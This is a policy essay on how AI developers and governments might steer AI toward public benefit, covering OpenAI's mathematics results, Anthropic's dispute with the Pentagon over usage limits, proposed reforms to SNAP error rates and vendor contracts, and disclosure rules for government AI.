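In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it works on mathematics to extend human knowledge and to give scientists the model that produced the results. It adds that testing unreleased models on mathematics helps it build those tools sooner. It also promises to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding the major results that AI produces. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reports a further pledge of $5 million.

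Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the results themselves in the same Proofs and Prompts post as Doğan. He notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages, too many for one person to absorb. He expects a community of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they do human ones. He also compares solving hard problems to finding longitude, a skill that once won great rewards but became unnecessary with satellite navigation.

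The comparison with longitude works for someone who only wants the answer. A sailor needs to know where the ship is, and an engineer may need to know only that a theorem is true. It works badly for students, because satellite navigation did not take away exercises that taught sailors some other skill they still needed. But ordinary mathematicians also get useful help from the same models. Coda Story describes Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, who gave Claude a problem that had stumped him and had a solution within 30 minutes. He was relieved to escape a dead end, but also disconcerted. Messerschmidt chose to use AI on his own problem, a choice the medallists find missing from the companies' race.

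The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that mathematicians launched in September, objects mainly on grounds of consent, saying that mathematicians did not ask for the October release (AHM, 2026). OpenAI says it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and drew on its recommendations. AHM replies that the group's first recommendation was that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all. If AHM describes the advice correctly, OpenAI followed advice on how to publish its results but not on whether to pursue them.

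### Where the computing power goes

A developer has to divide a limited supply of chips among research on its next models, paying customers' requests, and projects for the public. That division would be better evidence of its priorities than its announcements are. For mathematics, outsiders can estimate a small part of the division.

OpenAI says the average result in its October release took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its top subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000, which would put the 372 results at $37,000 to $372,000. If the model used the same amount on each of the 4,000 problems it attempted, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million. Either way, the $5 million that OpenAI pledged is probably more than the computing for the release cost.

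These sums cover only one project and leave out the cost of training the model, which is presumably much larger. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power went into the Riemann proof.

Neither company's mathematics announcement shows what else the same chips could have done, or what share of the company's computing goes to public benefit. Financial accounts would not show this either, because a listed American company must report research spending separately from the cost of serving customers but does not have to break down the research by purpose, such as better coding tools or better help for patients.

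The categories also overlap. OpenAI presents its mathematical results as a gift to science and a test of its models, and they also advertise the company. A benefits assistant such as Maryland's can be both a public service and a paid contract. A developer could therefore report a large "public benefit" share without changing anything it does. A more useful figure would be how much computing goes to work that neither brings in revenue nor improves the developer's models.

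### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Developers also influence who benefits by restricting how their models are used. A major test of such restrictions began in January 2026, when Pentagon leaders wrote in a memo that the military should be able to put AI to "any lawful use". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* explains that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude on those terms even in its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

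The dispute became public in February. Huamani (2026), in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*, reports that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or compromise what the military buys. Trump also used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic and Claude. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

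Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation illegal retaliation. That month US District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's order. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and could give no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

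After Lin's ruling, the government was expected to appeal, and Anthropic still had a narrower case pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., against a second designation the Pentagon had made under a different law.

Anthropic's refusal is evidence that revenue alone doesn't decide what developers do, because the company put its federal business at risk. It may have gained something in return, such as the trust of other customers and its own staff, but a company that cared only about the next contract would have signed.

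### Who should set the limits

The government argues that a vendor should not set military policy, because voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's managers. If every supplier added its own exceptions, officers might have to work out during an operation which company's software they could use for what. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but she objected to the government punishing a company for its views, which goes much further than declining to buy its product.

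Justice Department lawyers also argued that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. A buyer who cannot inspect a model does have to trust its maker, but that would also be true of OpenAI's models. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

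Other critics think Congress, rather than the Pentagon or a company, should decide. A contract for any lawful use permits whatever Congress has not forbidden, and Congress passed much of American surveillance law before software could read and connect the records of millions of people. An official could obey these laws and still do things their drafters never considered.

A developer's exceptions are a weak substitute for legislation. They apply only to that developer's models, and the developer can drop them. They also reflect its own view of who needs protection. Anthropic's exception for mass surveillance covers Americans, so it doesn't protect people in other countries. OpenAI signed within hours, so the Pentagon never had to go without a frontier developer, whatever limits OpenAI obtained. Congress could write a rule that covers every supplier and any system the military builds for itself.

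## What could steer AI toward broadly useful purposes

Banning one use of AI does not make an institution choose a better one. If AI is to be used to find people who are missing out on benefits, someone has to reward the benefits agency for finding them or do the work in its place. Changing what the agency is held accountable for is probably the strongest way to steer it. Funding new tools is a weaker way unless the payment depends on results.

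### Putting wrongful denials into the error rate

A state's payment error rate will soon decide how much of its residents' food aid it must pay for, and the rate covers only households that receive the aid. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a state denies every application and scores a payment error rate of zero. One repair would be to count the benefits that eligible households should have received and did not:

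revised rate = (payment errors + benefits wrongly refused) ÷ (benefits paid + benefits wrongly refused)

A state that refused everybody would then score 100%.

Suppose a state pays out $1 billion a year in benefits and can afford one of two equally priced AI tools. The flagging tool picks out risky cases, and staff ask those households for more documents. This stops $25 million of overpayments, but families who cannot find the papers lose $20 million they were entitled to. The application helper explains the questions and checks documents before people send them in. Eligible families gain $50 million, with mistakes in both directions totaling $5 million.

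All the figures in the table are invented. The last row assumes that Congress sets each state's share of the cost at three-quarters of its revised rate, which leaves the state's starting bill almost unchanged.

| $ million a year | No new tool | Flagging tool | Application helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits paid | 1,000 | 955 | 1,050 |
| Payment errors | 100 | 75 | 105 |
| Benefits wrongly refused | 120 | 140 | 70 |
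| Present error rate | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| State's bill under the present law | 150 | 48 | 158 |
| Revised error rate | 19.6% | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| State's bill at three-quarters of the revised rate | 147 | 141 | 123 |

Under the present law, the flagging tool saves the state $102 million and the helper adds about $8 million to its bill. Under the revised rate, the helper saves $24 million and the flagging tool saves $7 million. Part of the flagging tool's advantage under the present law comes from the steps in the scale, because the tool moves the state down two bands. But even on a smooth scale that charged $1.50 for each dollar of payment error, the state would pay less with the flagging tool ($113 million) than with the helper ($158 million).

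The example may understate the helper's benefits. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes an application process full of confusion and accidental mistakes, so a good helper might also prevent some payment errors.

Congress could not simply tie money to the existing measure of denials, the Case and Procedural Error Rate. According to *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from FNS, the federal agency that runs the programme, reviewers count an error if the decision was wrong, the letter was late or unclear, or staff broke a procedural rule. In fiscal 2023 they found some error in 44.5% of refusals and terminations, but a wrong decision in only 17%. FRAC takes a rate above 50% to mean that a state wrongly refused or cut off most of its eligible applicants and participants, though the rate doesn't show that. If this rate carried a penalty, a state could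 lower it by having a language model rewrite its letters, which would make refusals easier to understand without correcting the wrong ones.

The measure also misses some refusals that matter. If an applicant cannot get through by phone for the required interview, the state can refuse the application for a missed interview, and reviewers will count the refusal as correct. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* describes a study of about ten years of one state's records. The state refused 35% of new applications on procedural grounds, nearly as many as it approved. Some of those families would have been ineligible because of their income anyway, but nobody knows how many.

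A better measure would therefore need reviewers to contact a random sample of refused families, work out who qualified, and estimate how much each should have received. That would be slow and expensive, and the estimates would fluctuate from year to year, as payment error rates already do. Even so, the gap between states suggests that many could do better. *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* reports error rates of 28.57% for Pennsylvania and 82.30% for Georgia, under the same federal rules.

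### What help with an application achieves

The revised rate would leave out people who never apply. The best evidence on how to reach them comes from an experiment in Pennsylvania with 31,888 people aged 60 or over (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019, *Take-Up and Targeting*). All of them had Medicaid, so most were probably eligible for food aid, but none received it.

The economists randomly assigned people to three equal-sized groups. One group heard nothing. Another got a letter and a reminder postcard from the state saying they probably qualified, with a state phone number to call. The third got almost the same letter and postcard, but with the number of a nonprofit, Benefits Data Trust. Its staff asked callers about their circumstances, filled in and submitted the form, and helped them collect documents.

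| Within nine months | No contact | Letter and reminder | Letter, reminder and help by phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for food aid | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Share of applicants the state rejected | 23.3% | 26.6% | 25.5% |
| Cost of the outreach per extra person enrolled | | About $20 | About $60 |

The help tripled enrolment. The state rejected applicants at about the same rate in every group, so the help did not fill the system with hopeless claims. About 90% of the effect remained after 23 months.

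Adding help to the letter costs more per person enrolled, and the average cost understates how much more. Among 10,000 people, the letter alone enrolled 470 extra people for about $9,400, while the letter with help enrolled 1,180 for about $70,800. The additional 710 people cost about $86 each, which is still far less than the average benefit for older people, about $1,500 a year. The nonprofit's staff spent 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply. A language model could probably do much of that work now, although the experiment used no AI.

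The people the letters prompted to enroll qualified for smaller benefits, were less sick, and were more likely to speak English as their main language than people who enrolled without prompting. About 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they seemed needier than those who did. A chatbot that waits for questions would probably miss the same people.

### Paying vendors for right answers

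Medicare's prior authorization pilot pays its companies only when they deny a request. A contract could instead pay for correct decisions in both directions. Suppose the company thinks there is a probability *q* that a request meets the rules, and earns *A* for a correct approval and *D* for a correct denial. Approving earns it qA on average and denying earns it (1 − q)D, so it should approve when

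q > D ÷ (A + D)

| Pay for a correct approval | Pay for a correct denial | The company approves when the chance that the request is valid exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $200 | 100%, so it never gains by approving |
| $200 | $200 | 50% |
| $300 | $100 | 25% |

The buyer can use the ratio to specify how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a wrongful denial does three times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the contract should look like the bottom row.

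Rechecking every decision would be unaffordable, but checking a sample is enough. If independent clinicians reviewed one request in 20 without seeing the company's answer, a $200 payment tied to each review would give the company an average stake of $10 in each request. At $40 a review, the checks would cost Medicare an average of $2 per request.

How well this works depends on how accurately the clinicians judge the decisions. If they get 20% of the verdicts wrong, the difference in pay between a right and a wrong decision shrinks to 60% of the amount set in the contract. More basically, a buyer who mainly wants lower spending has no reason to sign such a contract. The Medicare pilot offers no comparison either, but Medicare could create one by switching a single state to two-way payment.

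A state could pay a vendor for each eligible person it enrols in benefits. On the Pennsylvania figures, a vendor that wrote to 10,000 people and offered help would enrol 1,760 of them and, at $100 each, collect $176,000. About 580 of those people would have enrolled anyway, so the state would pay about $149 for each extra enrolment. The state could avoid this by having the vendor leave a random group uncontacted and paying only for the difference in enrolment between the groups.

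The vendor would also look for the people who are easiest to sign up, and in Pennsylvania those who responded most readily were less needy. A higher fee for enrolling people with larger entitlements would discourage this, but it would also tempt the vendor to understate their incomes, so the state would have to audit a sample of the new cases before paying.

### Guaranteeing a market

Sometimes nobody builds a useful product because the likely buyers cannot pay enough. In an advance market commitment, funders promise to top up the price of a product that does not yet exist in the right form or quantity, and they pay only when customers buy it.

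The main precedent is a 2009 commitment to subsidize vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies already sold such vaccines in rich countries but had little reason to build factories to supply poor ones, whose governments could bargain the price down once the factories were built. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. A company that promised to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each received a top-up that roughly doubled the price of its early doses. Most of the eligible countries now give the vaccine to children. But the commitment had no control group, and since the vaccine already existed in some form, the case is better evidence that a guarantee expands production than that it leads to inventions.

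In a hypothetical version for AI, a benefits assistant costs $20 million to build and test, then $2 for each household it helps. Once it exists, states can push the price down to $3. With five million households, the developer would recover only $5 million of the $20 million, so it does not build the assistant. If funders add $5 for each of the first four million households that receive benefits they are entitled to, the developer comes out $5 million ahead. The funders pay nothing if the assistant fails.

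The comparison breaks down because poor countries wanted the vaccine but lacked the money, whereas an agency may not want an assistant that raises its spending. The top-up would then have to reach the agency too. As general models make such tools cheaper to build, the problem will more often be a lack of willing buyers than a lack of products.

The closest American measures of 2026 have different aims. Bill text from the Senate Commerce Committee includes a section on federal grand challenges in AI. Such contests usually reward whoever solves a problem first, without guaranteeing that anyone will buy the solution. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce invites groups of American companies to propose packages of AI technology for sale abroad. This creates demand for American AI in general rather than for particular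 uses.

### The size of the existing funds

The Public Benefit Innovation Fund, the best-known fund for benefits access, has given $8.5 million to eight projects. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that private donors, including the Ballmer Group and the Gates Foundation, provided the money for tools that help people get food aid, Medicaid, housing and unemployment benefits. The Beeck Center calls the sum a "rounding error" compared with what governments could invest.

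Nobody can give the exact proportion, because the federal inventory does not record what AI costs, but individual items give some sense of scale. Brookings reports that the federal Technology Modernization Fund has put $51 million into AI projects, including $18.2 million for generative AI for diplomacy at the State Department. The Department of Health and Human Services offered states $6 million to expand pilots of predictive risk scoring in child welfare, the kind of tool Allegheny County uses.

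The largest pressure on states' choices about AI comes from the new food-aid cost share, which would move roughly $9 billion a year onto the states according to their payment error rates. That is about a thousand times the size of the fund for access. A $1 million grant can pay for a good pilot, but it will not outweigh a $100 million penalty when a state decides what to keep running.

Small sums can still do a lot if they fund the right work. At Pennsylvania's cost of $60 a person, $8.5 million would enrol about 140,000 people. The cost per person would probably rise once a programme had enrolled everyone who responds to a letter.

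### Rules and disclosure

Public records of agencies' compliance with the American rules for high-impact AI are often incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. Outsiders cannot tell from a blank field whether the agency did the work.

Agencies also read the definition differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a use as high-impact only if the AI's output was the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labeled similar uses high-impact even though it noted that staff did not rely on the output alone. An agency can therefore avoid the rules by describing its officers as the real decision-makers.

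The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public bodies use them to grant, cut or reclaim benefits. Public bodies must assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and must register it in an EU database. Police, migration and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public section. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk requirements, so Europe does not yet have a compliance record to compare with the American one.

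The British government tells its central departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that affects the public, so outsiders can read how the Department for Work and Pensions tested its letter scanner and its fraud model. These records contain far more explanation than American inventory entries.

All three systems assess whether a use is safe enough, but none requires an agency to say what else it could do with the same data and who would benefit. Adding that question to the American form would take almost no effort. An agency that scores claims for fraud would then have to explain publicly why it does not also look for people it has underpaid, though many agencies would probably answer in one bland sentence.

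Learning what steers AI toward broadly useful purposes would require better measurement of its results. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C., on whether they measure the results of their AI. On its four-level scale, 29 were at the lowest level, 15 at the second, seven at the third, and none at the highest.

### Building the protection first

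Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) draws on climate policy, where governments have sped up low-emission technologies so that these can replace dirtier ones. It proposes that other fields also bring forward technologies that reduce the risks of others, building on an earlier version of the idea in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes a much older example of the same impulse, the Mohists of ancient China, who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making attacks impractical.

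Suppose an agency's flagging tool causes 10,000 wrongful denials a year, and a second tool could find and reverse 6,000 of them. If the agency adds the second tool three years after the first, 18,000 families go without help they would have had if both tools had started together.

Starting small can have a similar effect. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) mainly argues for slow growth because people learn about the risks, but it also assumes that a harmful technology is less likely to be fixed as it spreads. Robodebt fits that assumption. Refunding a few hundred people in a trial would have been easy, but compensating hundreds of thousands has taken years.

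Some economists doubt that slowing anything down helps. The model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that large organisations get new capabilities first and use them for protection, while small groups that might do harm get them *T* years later. If capabilities grow at a rate *g* a year, AI gives small groups a share *x* of the newest ones at once, and science produces protective and harmful technologies equally often, then

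protective ÷ harmful capabilities = 1 ÷ ((1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)^T + x)

| Growth a year, with a ten-year lag | AI gives small groups nothing early | AI gives small groups half at once | AI gives small groups everything at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.63 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

In the model, faster science widens the protectors' lead, and AI narrows it again. The model is of limited use here because it treats large organisations as the protectors, whereas in Australia and the Netherlands the government caused the harm.

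Other critics accept the aim but doubt the method. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the coordination needed to delay risky technologies may be hard to achieve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that defences would have to work in every relevant domain. If ten independent defences each work 95% of the time, all ten will hold only about 60% of the time. That is a serious problem when one failure could be a catastrophe, but it matters much less in public benefits, where a tool that reverses six in ten wrongful denials is still worth having.

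Protective tools can also help attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Similarly, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that surveillance may prevent harm where many people have advanced AI, but Chinese police have used facial recognition against protest.

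### When one model can do every job

Most of these instruments date from when an agency had to build or buy a separate system for each task. An agency with a capable general model can change the model's use by rewriting an instruction, so instruments keep their force only if they act on the result rather than the tool.

| Instrument | Effect when changing the target is cheap | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
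| Counting wrongful denials | Stronger, because agencies can respond in weeks | Congress, with the Department of Agriculture to do the sampling |
| Paying for correct decisions | Holds for vendors, but does not reach staff who use a general model themselves | The agency that signs the contract |
| Grants to build helpful tools | Weaker, because the tool may be easy to turn to other uses | Donors and budget offices |
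| Top-ups for each household helped | Holds, if someone verifies the households | Donors and budget offices |
| An inventory of tools | Weaker, because one entry can cover any task | The White House budget office, which could ask for tasks instead |
| Developing protective tools first | Weaker, because both abilities arrive in the same model | Research funders and developers |
| A duty to prove a debt before collecting it | Holds, whatever the agency uses | Legislatures and courts |

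General models can speed up bad measures as well as good ones. Australia took years to design Robodebt, but an agency with a general model could set up something like it in an afternoon. This makes the legal duty in the last row more valuable than before.

Developers can decide who gets which of a general model's abilities first, though they cannot release its protective uses before its harmful ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes this for cybersecurity, with approaches that range from promoting access for defenders to denying access by default. A developer could use the same idea to influence who benefits, for example by giving legal-aid offices free access to its best model before selling that access to debt collectors. Like usage restrictions, this would cover only that developer's models, and a debt collector could rent one from another company.

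Outside helpers lack data most of all. The Pennsylvania experiment was possible because the state gave the nonprofit a list of about 230,000 older people on Medicaid and marked who already had food aid. Software could not have enrolled the rest automatically, because the rules depend on details that only the applicant can supply, such as some household expenses. Someone had to ask applicants for these details, and general models are now good at doing that.

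A governor could therefore start without Congress by matching the state's own records and sharing the resulting list, under privacy rules, with a group paid only for the extra people it enrols. The obstacle is that, from October 2027, a state in the top band of the new cost-share scale would owe about $225 a year for each older person who enrolled at the average benefit. Congress could remove that obstacle by exempting newly reached households from the cost share for their first few years.
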